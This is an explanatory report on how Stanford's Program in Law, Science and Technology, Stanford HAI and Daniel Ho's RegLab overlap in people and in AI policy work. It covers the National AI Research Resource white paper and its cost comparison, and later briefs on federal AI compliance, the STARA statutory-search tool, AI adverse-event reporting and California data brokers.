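# How Stanford's Program in Law, Science and Technology and Stanford HAI work together on AI policy

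## The two organizations and the professors who belong to both

The Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology (LST) is part of Stanford Law School. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute that draws on the whole university, including the law school. Both are interested in how governments use and regulate AI, and several law professors belong to both. The most prominent is Daniel Ho, who also directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests data and AI tools with government agencies. A policy paper with Ho's name on it can therefore come from the law school, HAI, RegLab or Ho alone, so it does not necessarily state an institution's view.

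### LST

Mark Lemley, an intellectual property scholar, directs LST, according to Stanford Law School's *Mark A. Lemley*. Roland Vogl is executive director of both LST and CodeX, the law school's center for legal informatics. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology* lists four aims for the program: to give every law student coursework in the field, to raise professional and public understanding of technical and ethical challenges, to promote "informed public policies on science and technology", and to add to the international exchange of ideas. AI does not appear in any of the four, but AI policy fits under the third.

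Much of the work LST presents as its own concerns intellectual property. In its Juelsgaard clinic, students represent nonprofits, start-ups, inventors and others in matters of innovation law. Its best-documented research project is a database of patent lawsuits. Law students tracked every patent suit in the US district courts from 2000 to 2015, about 55,000 in all, and sorted the plaintiffs by whether they made products or only held patents.

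Companies and law firms can sponsor LST by paying an annual fee, and LST calls these sponsors affiliates. Stanford Law School's *LST Affiliates Program* lets them nominate speakers, suggest conference content and give their views on research at a yearly advisory board meeting. It describes the sponsors as supporting work "across the centers currently housed within the program", which suggests that LST is more an umbrella organization for centers and professors than a single research group.

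### HAI

Stanford launched HAI in March 2019. Its founders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning, together with John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. According to Stanford HAI's *About*, it draws on faculty and students from all seven of Stanford's schools, including the law school.

On May 4, 2026, the university announced that it was merging HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative with its own research centers and a computing cluster called Marlowe. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) attributes the merger to the mathematics and computing infrastructure that AI and data science share. The merged institute kept the HAI name and has more than 400 scholars in its network. Landay, one of three co-directors in 2025, is now its sole director, while Li and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president,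 co-chair the advisory council. The centers from Stanford Data Science study subjects such as astrophysics, neuroscience and causal inference. None of them is a law center, so the merger made HAI much larger but did not obviously bring it closer to the law school.

HAI has its own policy staff. Russell Wald, its executive director, rose through the policy side of the institute and set up its policy and society initiative. HAI's 2025 annual report lists Elena Cryst as director of policy and society, along with policy fellows whose titles cover privacy, California and international affairs. HAI would therefore have a policy operation even without the law professors, who contribute legal expertise and, in Ho's case, a lab.

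### What the HAI titles mean

Professors whose main post is elsewhere at Stanford can be associate directors, senior fellows or faculty affiliates of HAI. Some people are both associate directors and senior fellows.

Associate directors help run the institute. Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) lists their duties as engaging faculty and students across the university, helping to develop and carry out HAI's research and programs, and leading its dealings with government, industry and civil society in their own fields. Stanford HAI (2023) later appointed three new associate directors for three-year terms and described the work as managing strategic direction, leading events and making time for journalists and policymakers.

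The duties of a senior fellow are vaguer. Stanford HAI added six senior fellows in February 2025, bringing the total to 22, and said little more than that they would collaborate with its researchers and contribute to its initiatives (Stanford HAI, 2025). Many senior fellows are eminent, and the title carries prestige, but it does not by itself put them in charge of anything.

Faculty affiliates apply for the status, and any member of the Stanford faculty may do so. Stanford HAI's *Become HAI Affiliated Faculty* invites them to take part in seed grant programs, seminars, workshops, committees and teaching, and puts them on a mailing list. This is closer to membership than to office. (It also has nothing to do with being an LST affiliate, which means paying to sponsor the program.)

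Stanford's university-wide profiles are no help in telling the grades apart, because they file senior fellowships and faculty affiliations alike under "academic appointments".

### Who holds which

LST's faculty list in April 2026 included Ho, Julian Nyarko, Nathaniel Persily and two colleagues for whom it gives no HAI post. The HAI titles of Ho, Nyarko and Persily are harder to determine because Stanford's listings disagree and some are clearly out of date.

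Ho has been an associate director of HAI twice. HAI first gave him the title in December 2019, with a particular focus on policymakers and governments. In November 2023 he moved to a senior fellowship, and the 2025 annual report still lists him as a senior fellow. But Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho* calls him an associate director in a summary of a New York Times article from July 2026, and by November 25, 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* again listed him among the faculty associate directors. He also remains a senior fellow. He must have regained the title between the annual report and July 2026. The merger happened in that period, but its announcement does not mention his return. LST's April 2026 list has Ho only as a senior fellow, which may have been correct at the time.

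Nyarko, who uses computational methods to study contracts, is the difficult one. He became an associate director in November 2023 in the same round that moved Ho out, so his three years would have run out in November 2026. The listings since then, and for some months before, point both ways:

- In February 2026 Stanford Law School's *Tech Law and Policy* had him as associate director and senior fellow.
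- In April 2026 both LST's faculty list and Stanford University's *Julian Nyarko* had him as senior fellow only.
- In October 2026 Stanford HAI's *Julian Nyarko* still gave both titles.
- In November 2026 Stanford Law School's *Julian Nyarko* gave the senior fellowship alone.

On November 25, Nyarko's individual entry in HAI's directory carried both titles, but he was missing from the directory's list of faculty associate directors. The same was true of two other professors, Chris Manning and Surya Ganguli, which suggests that HAI updates the list before the individual entries. But Ge Wang and Amy Zegart, who started their three-year terms alongside Nyarko, were still on the list, so the end of his term can't fully explain his absence. Nyarko is probably now a senior fellow and a former associate director, though I can't be more certain without an announcement from HAI.

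Persily is less closely tied to HAI. He works on election law and the governance of technology, and Stanford University's *Nathaniel Persily* listed him as an HAI faculty affiliate at the end of November 2026. His senior fellowship is at a different Stanford institute, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He also teaches a course on governing AI that students can take through law, communication, computer science or political science, which shows that law professors can work across the campus without going through HAI.

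Stanford HAI's *Mark A. Lemley* describes Lemley as "Faculty" and director of LST but gives him no HAI post. In July 2024, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Mark Lemley* listed him as an HAI faculty affiliate. HAI's biography is probably the more out of date, since it credits him with seven books and 167 articles, while the other credits him with 11 and 218. Either way, Lemley runs LST but has a weaker connection to HAI than Ho or Nyarko, who merely appear on LST's faculty list.

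| Professor | Role in LST | Latest HAI post | Earlier HAI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ho | Faculty list (April 2026) | Associate director and senior fellow (November 2026) | Associate director from December 2019, senior fellow from November 2023 |
| Julian Nyarko | Faculty list (April 2026) | Senior fellow (November 2026); associate directorship probably over | Associate director from November 2023 |
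| Nathaniel Persily | Faculty list (April 2026) | Faculty affiliate (November 2026) | None known |
| Mark Lemley | Director | "Faculty", with no post (undated) | Faculty affiliate (July 2024) |

### Whose lab is RegLab?

If RegLab belonged to HAI, then anything Ho's team produced there would be HAI's work too. HAI has given more than one answer.

Stanford HAI has not consistently described RegLab as part of the institute. The 2025 annual report lists RegLab among ten centers, labs and collaborators, and describes all those outside its two featured centers as "a part of the institute and critical partners". But in April 2026, Stanford HAI listed RegLab as a research partner, a category for centers and labs "across Stanford and beyond" that it distinguished from the centers within HAI. Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs*, as of November 25, 2026, also does not list RegLab among the centers within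 the institute.

The simplest explanation for the differences between the lists is that the annual report put HAI's own centers and its outside partners together, under a sentence that fits only the centers. HAI uses nearly the same sentence elsewhere for its internal centers alone. All six organizations on the April list of partners, including a joint venture with Stanford's medical school and a long-running study of AI's effects on society, were also among the annual report's ten. Only three of the ten were on the November list of internal centers. The lists therefore don't show that RegLab was part of HAI and then left.

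The law school also counts RegLab among "the school's AI-driven centers, labs, and clinics". Ho already directed the lab when HAI appointed him in 2019. Stanford Law School's *Ho Joins HAI Leadership Team* mentions both roles but doesn't describe the lab as part of HAI.

It is therefore safe to call RegLab a Stanford lab, directed by a law professor, that partners with HAI, but not to call it "HAI's RegLab." The listings don't show who employs the lab's staff, who controls its budget or who signs its agreements with government agencies, and those facts would determine whether it is part of HAI in any meaningful sense. Until someone publishes them, RegLab's work should be credited to RegLab, even where HAI has published it.

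### The Stanford Law AI Initiative

Stanford Law School also has a newer body, the Stanford Law AI Initiative, which may be a more natural counterpart to HAI than LST is. The school describes the initiative as a hub that coordinates the school's AI research and brings together its centers, labs and clinics. Persily and Nyarko lead it. The school has since hired Irene Liu as executive director. She had advised the California Senate on AI and earlier worked as a lawyer at the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

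On paper, the Initiative and HAI overlap heavily. Both promote interdisciplinary research and teaching, work with industry and policymakers, hold conferences on AI governance and support executive education for lawyers, academics and policymakers. Each side also makes a fairly grand claim. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, calls HAI "the front door for AI at Stanford", while Liu calls the law school "the natural epicenter for defining the future of AI".

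The two differ mostly in scope. The Initiative coordinates work in a single school, and its subjects are those of a law faculty: intellectual property, civil rights, administrative and election law, corporate governance, and AI's effect on legal practice. HAI funds research in all seven schools, and much of it has nothing to do with law. The two overlap on the regulation of AI and its use by government, which Ho also works on. Neither has published a rule for dividing that work. Nyarko, who co-chairs the Initiative and holds a post at HAI, is well placed to keep them from duplicating each other's work, but there is no record of whether he does.

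Stanford Law School's *Affiliated Organizations* lists LST as one of 13 bodies under the Initiative, along with RegLab, CodeX and the Center for Internet and Society (a technology law and policy program). HAI is not among the 13.

### Staff moves, and the question of an agreement

People below the level of professor have also moved between the two sides. The clearest case is Jennifer King, a privacy researcher who was director of consumer privacy at the law school's Center for Internet and Society from 2018 to 2020, according to Stanford University's *Jennifer King*. She then joined HAI, where she is the privacy and data policy fellow. Stanford CIS's *Jen King* still lists her as a non-residential fellow of the center, and Stanford RegLab's *Jennifer King* lists her as a research affiliate of Ho's lab. Nyarko is a faculty affiliate of the same lab.

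King's career shows how easily a researcher can belong to HAI, a law school center and RegLab at once. It is weaker evidence of a link with LST, because her old job was at the Center for Internet and Society and one person's move does not amount to an exchange of staff.

Neither LST nor HAI has published a formal agreement between them. HAI did not include LST in its list of research partners in April 2026 or its list of internal centers in November 2026, and LST's description of itself mentions HAI only in the job titles of Ho and Nyarko. An unpublished memorandum could exist, but HAI can appoint law professors, and they can write for HAI, without the program's agreement.

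## The National Research Cloud: a law school course with HAI as its client

The law school and HAI have nonetheless worked closely on individual projects. The best documented is a 2021 law school course on how the federal government could give academic AI researchers computing power and data. HAI was the client, its staff helped teach the course, and the resulting white paper went to a federal task force that HAI had urged Congress to create.

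### From an open letter to an act of Congress

In October 2019 Li and Etchemendy, then HAI's co-directors, proposed a public computing cloud that would also give researchers access to federal datasets. After consulting other universities, they announced in March 2020 that 21 had joined Stanford in calling for it, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Supporters called the proposal the National Research Cloud, but its name in law and in current use is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

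The argument for the National Research Cloud was that universities could no longer afford advanced AI research. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King et al., 2021), the white paper that came out of the course, later gave figures to support this. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, cost DeepMind an estimated $25 million or more. Carnegie Mellon's entire Robotics Institute had a budget of $90 million in 2019. In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into academia as industry, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia.

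The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, also recommended the cloud in March 2020. HAI then worked with a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups to get the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act through Congress, and it became law on January 1, 2021. The act created only a task force to plan the cloud, and Li became a member.

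### Law 807Z

In a policy practicum, law students research a policy question for a client. Stanford Law School's *Creating a National Research Cloud (Law 807Z)* lists Ho as the instructor and HAI as the client, and describes the end product as "a public report on behalf of HAI". The course began with two questions: how to fill the cloud with useful data without breaking privacy law, and how involved the government should be in building and running it.

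HAI was an unusual client because two of its staff members, Jennifer King and Russell Wald, taught the course with Ho. Wald, then HAI's director of policy, had also lobbied for the act. In Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), he explained that HAI wanted to hand the task force a report and tell it, "We just made your job significantly easier."

The teaching assistant was Christopher Wan, a law and business student who had worked as a software engineer at Facebook. Wan and Ho started to map out the problems in October 2020, before Congress had passed the act. The course ran for two terms in 2021 with 14 student researchers from law, engineering, computer science, economics and business, according to Stanford HAI's *Student Perspective* (2021). (The white paper thanks only 13 by name, so the fourteenth may be Wan.)

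Small teams of students studied existing research clouds, read the relevant law and interviewed officials, technologists and privacy lawyers. Wan led the intellectual property team, which interviewed media and entertainment companies. In the spring, Wan began turning all the teams' findings into a draft. On August 5, 2021, the authors held a feedback session with people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They published the white paper in October and submitted it in response to the government's request for information on the NAIRR.

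### What the white paper recommended

Ho and colleagues recommended that the government start by paying for researchers to use commercial cloud services. It would do this by expanding CloudBank, an existing program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic science. Alongside this, it would pay for a pilot of publicly owned computers to test them as an alternative.

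Access would begin with faculty whose universities allow them to lead research projects, and students could work under them. Every eligible researcher would get a basic allowance without a full grant application, and those who needed more would compete for it. Ho and colleagues based this design partly on Compute Canada, which supplied computing to Canadian academics and found that its basic allowance was enough for most research groups. They left out start-ups, partly because more than 627,000 businesses open in the US each year and there would be no good way to decide which of them were doing research.

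More of the white paper is about data than about computing. Ho and colleagues wanted the cloud to concentrate on government data, since companies already have ways to share theirs. Researchers would automatically get access to data that is already public and would apply project by project for anything more sensitive. The cloud would start with low-risk material such as satellite images. The government charged about $600 for each Landsat satellite image until it made the images free in 2008, after which they produced an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year in economic benefits. Agencies would get to use the cloud's computers as an incentive to contribute data.

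Records about people are harder to share because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal data with each other and disclose it without consent. If the cloud were a federal agency, every transfer of records to it would count as sharing between agencies. Ho and colleagues therefore recommended that it not be an agency, and that agency staff have no access to data combined from several agencies. Agencies would also have to remove information that identified individuals before releasing data to the cloud. Researchers could then work on sensitive data in monitored online "data safe rooms."

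This reasoning also shaped the recommended organization. The cloud would start as a federally funded research and development center, which an outside body runs for the government, attached to an agency that held useful data. Being close to one agency makes its data easier to get, but becomes awkward once the cloud has data from many agencies and its own computers. In the long run, Ho and colleagues preferred a public-private partnership governed by agency officials, academics and people from the technology industry.

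### Renting computers or owning them

Ho and colleagues compared the cost of commercial and public computing using Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was the world's fastest when it was completed in 2018. The government's budget allowed up to $155 million to build it, up to $15 million for one-off engineering and about $15 million for five years of maintenance. With interest, the total came to about $192 million.

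Summit has 27,648 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, the type of chip that does most of the computation in training AI. The authors priced the same number of V100s on Amazon Web Services (AWS), using its cheapest plan and a 10% discount that one major university had negotiated. AWS quoted prices for at most three years, so the authors extrapolated to five.

| | Summit | AWS in constant use | AWS in fluctuating use |
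|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over five years | About $192 million | About $1.44 billion | About $540 million |
| Multiple of Summit's cost | 1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Discount from list price needed to match Summit | None | 88% | About 68% |

The white paper gives the multiples and the 88% figure, and the AWS totals and the 68% figure are calculated from them. In constant use, AWS costs 7.5 times as much as Summit after the 10% discount. Its list price is therefore about 8.3 times Summit's cost and would have to fall by 88% to match it.

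The assumptions in the fluctuating case favor AWS: researchers use the chips at peak for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and pay nothing when the chips are idle. Ho and colleagues justified this with an estimate that chips used for training AI sit idle 30% of the time, but five days of 8.4 hours is 42 hours, only a quarter of a week.

The Summit figure, however, probably leaves out much of the cost of electricity and staff. The paper acknowledged that it might not cover all costs beyond hardware, and noted that Oak Ridge's computing facility had requested $225 million in 2021 to run all its systems. If Summit alone cost that much to run every year, its five-year total would rise to about $1.3 billion, still below AWS in constant use. But in the fluctuating case, extra running costs of only about $70 million a year would eliminate its cost advantage. The comparison therefore makes a strong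 case for owning computers that are nearly always busy, but a much weaker one otherwise.

The comparison had other limits. The government might negotiate a better price than a university, but its security rules could also raise the price. The comparison left out storage, where Compute Canada had found an even larger gap, and it held prices fixed for five years in a fast-changing market. Studies at individual universities also found owning cheaper, but by very different amounts. AWS cost 2.73 times as much as Purdue's own cluster and almost nine times as much as Virginia Tech's.

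Ho and colleagues still wanted to begin with the commercial cloud because it already existed and researchers knew how to use it. A new public cluster would take about two years to build, plus the time needed to choose a contractor.

### The objections

The plan drew criticism from opposite directions. Some critics of large technology companies feared that it would make those companies more powerful, while some supporters of free markets wanted the government to buy commercial cloud credits and build nothing. Ho, King and Wald answered both groups in an opinion piece, The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*

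They replied to the first group that a few companies already dominated AI research and that doing nothing would entrench them. The white paper adds that a public supercomputer would also involve buying hardware from a concentrated industry. Both points are fair, but neither shows that cloud credits wouldn't enrich cloud companies. If renting costs several times as much as owning, a program that starts with renting will pay those companies a lot. The best safeguard in the plan is the public pilot, which would give the government an alternative. Ho and colleagues wrote that the cloud was not "a tool of antitrust".

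The white paper disclosed that HAI had an interest in the subject. AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all gave HAI money or computing, and RegLab had received cloud credits from several programs. The paper stated that donors had no part in the research, although the authors asked companies for feedback. The cost comparison is some evidence of independence, since a cloud company would have been unlikely to pay for it.

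The authors replied to the free-market critics that commercial services could cost universities three to eight times as much as their own systems, and that the government had long experience building supercomputers.

The fear of surveillance is that a cloud full of government records could become a central file on everyone. Ho and colleagues responded with the privacy rules described above, which would make it hard for agencies to use the cloud to combine their files on individuals. The rules would do less to stop a researcher from using the basic allowance to develop surveillance technology. For that kind of work, they proposed a review only after someone complained, and would require an ethics statement in advance only from researchers who wanted restricted data or extra computing. They were wary of going further because they didn't want the government to police academic research. King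 asked whether people would want a political appointee to decide if a researcher could study a contested topic.

The white paper also mentions concerns about whether AI will transform the economy, how much energy it uses and whether it is too dangerous to fund at all, but answers them less fully. Ho and colleagues mostly accepted Congress's premise that the US should lead in AI, and argued that wider access would let more independent researchers study the harms.

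### What became of the NAIRR

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years and offer researchers computing power, data, software and training. President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. In its first two and a half years, it provided resources to about 900 teams of researchers and educators across all 50 states.

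In September 2026 NSF began to make the arrangement more permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations center with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The center will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data. The award is less than a fifth of what Summit cost and pays more for coordination than for computers.

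NSF also launched a related $100 million program in August 2026 that will initially support ten regional AI infrastructure hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). It has awarded another $83 million for research data systems. The new operations center will work with both programs.

Congress has been slower. In July 2023, members introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but it did not become law. The committee approved a new version 29 to 0 in June 2026, and there is no record of a floor vote since. A Senate version from April 2026 would give NSF a year to establish the resource, according to BillTrack50's *US S4441*. The House bill, as introduced, relied on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal appropriations, so even if it passes,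 the NAIRR might not get the steady public funding that a large public computing system would need.

The NAIRR of late 2026 most closely resembles the white paper's plan in its computing. It combines public and private resources, with more than 25 private-sector partners, and serves researchers and educators. NSF leads it and a university supercomputer center handles operations, whereas Ho and colleagues wanted a federally funded research center followed by a jointly governed partnership. It differs most from the plan on data. NSF's description of the operations center covers scientific datasets and national data systems, but not the tiered access to agencies' records that takes up much of the white paper.

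The parts that match are hard to credit to the white paper. NSF was already paying for commercial cloud computing through CloudBank and for supercomputers at universities. The San Diego center had built CloudBank's online portal. Neither NSF nor the San Diego center mentioned the white paper when they announced the operations center. Li sat on the task force and had guest-lectured in the course, so the white paper's ideas had a good chance of being heard, but that is not evidence that the task force adopted them.

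HAI's 2020 campaign can claim some credit for the task force, because it came before the act and both Stanford and Wald lobbied for the bill. The white paper appeared nine months after the act became law, so it can't share that credit. HAI goes further and describes the CREATE AI Act as "born from" its NAIRR proposal. That is a reasonable account of where the idea started, but it leaves out the security commission and the 21 other universities.

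### Who did the work

The law school offered the course through its Policy Lab program, and Ho led it. HAI provided the original proposal, two of the three instructors and the staff who helped edit the white paper. Practicum students contributed to eight of the nine chapters. Ho, King and Wald wrote the other, on research ethics, with two members of HAI's support team. Ho, the only law professor among the four authors, is not among the contributors to the chapters on privacy law, privacy technology and cybersecurity. King worked on both privacy chapters, so the paper is not solely Ho's legal analysis.

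HAI commissioned and published the white paper. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) presents it as a joint product with the law school, and Stanford RegLab also lists it. The course description had promised a report on HAI's behalf, but the paper states that its views are those of its authors. The safest description is a paper by four named authors, commissioned by HAI and produced in a law school course.

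Stanford University and Wald lobbied Congress for the task force separately from the course. After that campaign succeeded, the students researched how to design the cloud. LST has no visible role in either the lobbying or the course. The Policy Lab, a different law school program directed by former dean Paul Brest, ran the practicum.

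## Policy briefs and white papers by law professors

Since the 2021 white paper, HAI has continued to publish policy work by Ho, much of it based on research at RegLab. His team often writes an academic paper first and then a short version for policymakers, which HAI publishes as a policy brief. HAI says its policy publications include both academic work adapted in this way and original policy research.

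People from HAI and RegLab may collaborate on a brief by writing it, doing the underlying research or sharing the cost. In the weakest form of collaboration, HAI only publishes what RegLab has written.

### Did federal agencies follow the AI order?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a follow-up memo from the White House budget office gave federal agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a plan for complying with the memo. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked whether the agencies had done so. They searched public sources on 266 agencies, interviewed some of the new officers anonymously, and read the plans and budget requests available by October 20, 2024.

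Large agencies mostly complied. Of the 35 largest, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer and 30 had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Across all 266 agencies, only 30% had named an officer. The white paper relied on public information, so it would have missed unannounced appointments.

The authors called this a significant improvement on a 2019 order, under which only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required plans. The improvement is real but somewhat exaggerated, because they compared the 35 largest agencies with a different group of 40. Across agencies of all sizes, 55 published a plan or statement under the newer memo.

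Agencies gave the appointments less support than the totals suggest. Of the named officers, 89% already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. Among the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific money for AI. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office.

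Wang and colleagues recommended making the chief AI officers more visible, defining their role better and keeping senior leaders involved. HAI published the paper on January 17, 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order three days later.

This white paper was jointly written as well as jointly published. The two project leaders, Jennifer Wang and Mirac Suzgun, were students affiliated with RegLab. Caroline Meinhardt and Daniel Zhang worked on HAI's policy staff, and Kazia Nowacki was a lawyer at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. Ho was the only law professor. He also advised the government he was assessing, as a public member of the Administrative Conference and a member of the federal AI advisory committee.

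Each organization has described the paper a little differently. Stanford RegLab announced it as "a new RegLab white paper" but lists it as an HAI white paper. Stanford HAI credited the analysis to its policy team in its 2025 annual report. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* is the most accurate description because it credits scholars from all three organizations. An earlier HAI assessment, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), found that agencies had carried out previous AI mandates poorly.

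### Searching the law for outdated requirements

RegLab's best-known recent project is the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), an AI system that finds every provision of a certain kind in a body of law. This is difficult to do by hand. In the 1980s, the US Justice Department spent two years trying to count federal crimes and could only estimate that there were about 3,000.

Keyword searches miss provisions with unusual wording, and a single clause may make no sense on its own. One clause in the US Code mentions cost savings from moving agencies into "the Corporation". Readers need the surrounding text to learn which corporation this is and that the clause describes part of a plan the president had to send to Congress.

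Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, explained how STARA deals with this:

1. Software splits the legal code into passages of about 1,000 words and adds the headings, definitions and lead-in text that each passage depends on.
2. A user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
3. A broad keyword filter picks out several thousand candidates, though the user can choose to search everything.
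4. A language model judges each candidate against the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts details such as who must file a report.

The researchers tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists of provisions. Recall is the share of the listed provisions that STARA found, and precision is the share of its results that were correct.

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
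|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the US Code that require reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The results are impressive, but the precision figures are rough because the researchers checked only 50 results for each search. Three errors in 50 would be consistent with a true precision anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The recall figures also depend on the old lists. If people and STARA both used keywords and missed the same oddly worded provision, the test would not detect it. Surani and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They also corrected an earlier draft, which had reported 2,305 criminal provisions instead of 1,983 because it counted some twice.

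Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) also reports that STARA's design makes leading models up to three times as accurate as a general-purpose AI system on complex searches. The researchers compared tools from early 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so the advantage may now be smaller.

#### San Francisco

The San Francisco project began when one city department asked the City Attorney's Office which of its reporting rules were out of date, according to Apolitical's *STARA*. The office, which was already working with RegLab, widened the question to the whole city government. STARA searched 16 million words of city law and found 528 required reports, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). City lawyers then asked each department which reports were still useful, and drafted a 351-page proposal to delete or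 combine 36% of the requirements that were open to amendment, including one for a report every two years on newspaper racks.

City Attorney David Chiu said his office would probably never have attempted the project without STARA. City staff still decided what to cut, which required most of the judgment.

The brief also states that the number of required reports more than doubled between 2000 and 2025, while the city's workforce grew by 10%. The researchers had no old copies of the code, so their count for 2000 leaves out any requirement the city later repealed. They believed such repeals were rare, but if repeals were common, the true growth was slower.

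#### New York and other states

RegLab later searched 500 million words of law from all 50 states. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) reported that California's reporting requirements grew by 400% between 2000 and 2025 and that 30% of its ongoing reports may never have been completed. Maryland agencies identified 20% of theirs as candidates for elimination or merger. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000, while others took a few hours and attracted thousands of views. Democratic states had more requirements than Republican ones, but the difference was small relative to the total.

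In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state agencies to review their rules. Ho said in the governor's office's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026) that the state had used RegLab's methods to go through 18 million words of law. According to Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026), the order covers unnecessary notarization and requirements to mail or fax documents, pay by check or sign in ink. The order calls for a review, so it's too early to say how many rules New York will repeal.

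RegLab developed STARA. The 2025 brief had eight authors, all of whom worked at the lab, and only Ho's biography in the brief listed an HAI post. HAI's role in the brief was to publish it, but HAI and Stanford Impact Labs helped fund the research on the states. The Hewlett Foundation gives RegLab general support. But HAI's 2026 article says that scholars at "HAI and Stanford RegLab" developed the tool. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, published its own version of the same story, *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*, which introduces Ho as a SIEPR senior fellow.

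### Reporting AI failures

Later in June 2025, HAI published *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, an issue brief by Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Ho on what governments should do when AI systems fail after release. The brief proposes a system through which developers and users would report failures, misuse and unexpected behavior, as people already do for harms in other fields.

They argue that developers can test a model before release but can't anticipate everything people will do with it, and that most information about what happens afterwards stays inside companies. They compare this with social media, where governments had no systematic reports of harm and reacted only after a crisis. They also argue that a reporting system could start small, without a large new agency, and that the evidence it gathered would let governments regulate only where there was a real gap.

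This work makes an argument and, unlike the others discussed here, contains no measurements. The difficult part is getting companies to report failures that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, the academic version, takes up this problem. It came out four months after the brief, although the academic version usually comes first. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argued that a workable reporting system must give companies and users reasons to take part, handle large numbers of reports and fit into existing government systems. They saw such a system as a way to move from voluntary promises to enforceable rules.

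### Data brokers in California

A 2026 study of data brokers shows how badly mandatory reporting can work when nobody enforces it. Data brokers buy and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California requires them to register with the state, let people exercise six privacy rights, and post annual counts of five kinds of requests they receive.

Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers before the July 2025 deadline for posting these figures, and again 45 days after it. The share that posted everything rose from 6% to 9%, while 45% posted nothing at all. The researchers then examined how people could make requests to 250 of the brokers, and weighted the results to represent all 522:

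- 43% offered no way to exercise all six rights.
- 37% asked people to verify their identity for requests where California law forbids it.
- 64% made the process harder in at least one way, such as making people enter the same information on several forms. One opt-out request involved eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

The 9% figure is strict because a broker failed if it left out even one of the five counts. Even so, barely half of the brokers posted figures for the two most commonly reported kinds of request, to delete data and to stop selling it. The study also covered only registered companies, and those that ignore the registration rule are unlikely to be more careful about other rules. However, the brokers that did post figures reported fulfilling more than 80% of requests of most kinds.

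Gueorguieva and colleagues blamed the poor reporting partly on the penalties. A broker can be liable for $200 a day if it fails to register or to delete data on time, but there is no fine for failing to post the figures. They recommended adding one, as well as standardizing the format of the figures and the request forms. They also wanted people to be able to sue brokers. That would be the hardest change to win, because California legislators left out a general right to sue in a 2018 compromise with the technology industry, and the same issue has helped stall a federal privacy law.

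California has since launched a platform that lets residents send a single deletion or opt-out request to all registered brokers. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The platform should make those two rights much easier to use, but it won't make brokers post their figures.

This study is in some tension with RegLab's work on outdated laws. The researchers want stronger penalties for data brokers that don't file reports, while RegLab treats government agencies' failure to file as a reason to review the requirement. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports to Congress that agencies had to make public, and found only 42 in the official online repository. Most of the reports may be useless, or agencies may be avoiding scrutiny, and the count alone doesn't show which. The two positions are compatible if someone checks what each report is for before cutting it,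 as San Francisco's departments did.

#### From the study to the brief

Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (August 2026), the short version of the academic paper, recommends that other states adopt registration laws like California's, with automated requests, standard reporting and a right to sue. It also puts much more emphasis on AI than the longer paper does. Its evidence linking data brokers to AI is that 32 brokers told California they sell data to developers of generative AI. That is a good reason to look into the trade, but the study did not examine what the developers buy or how they use it.

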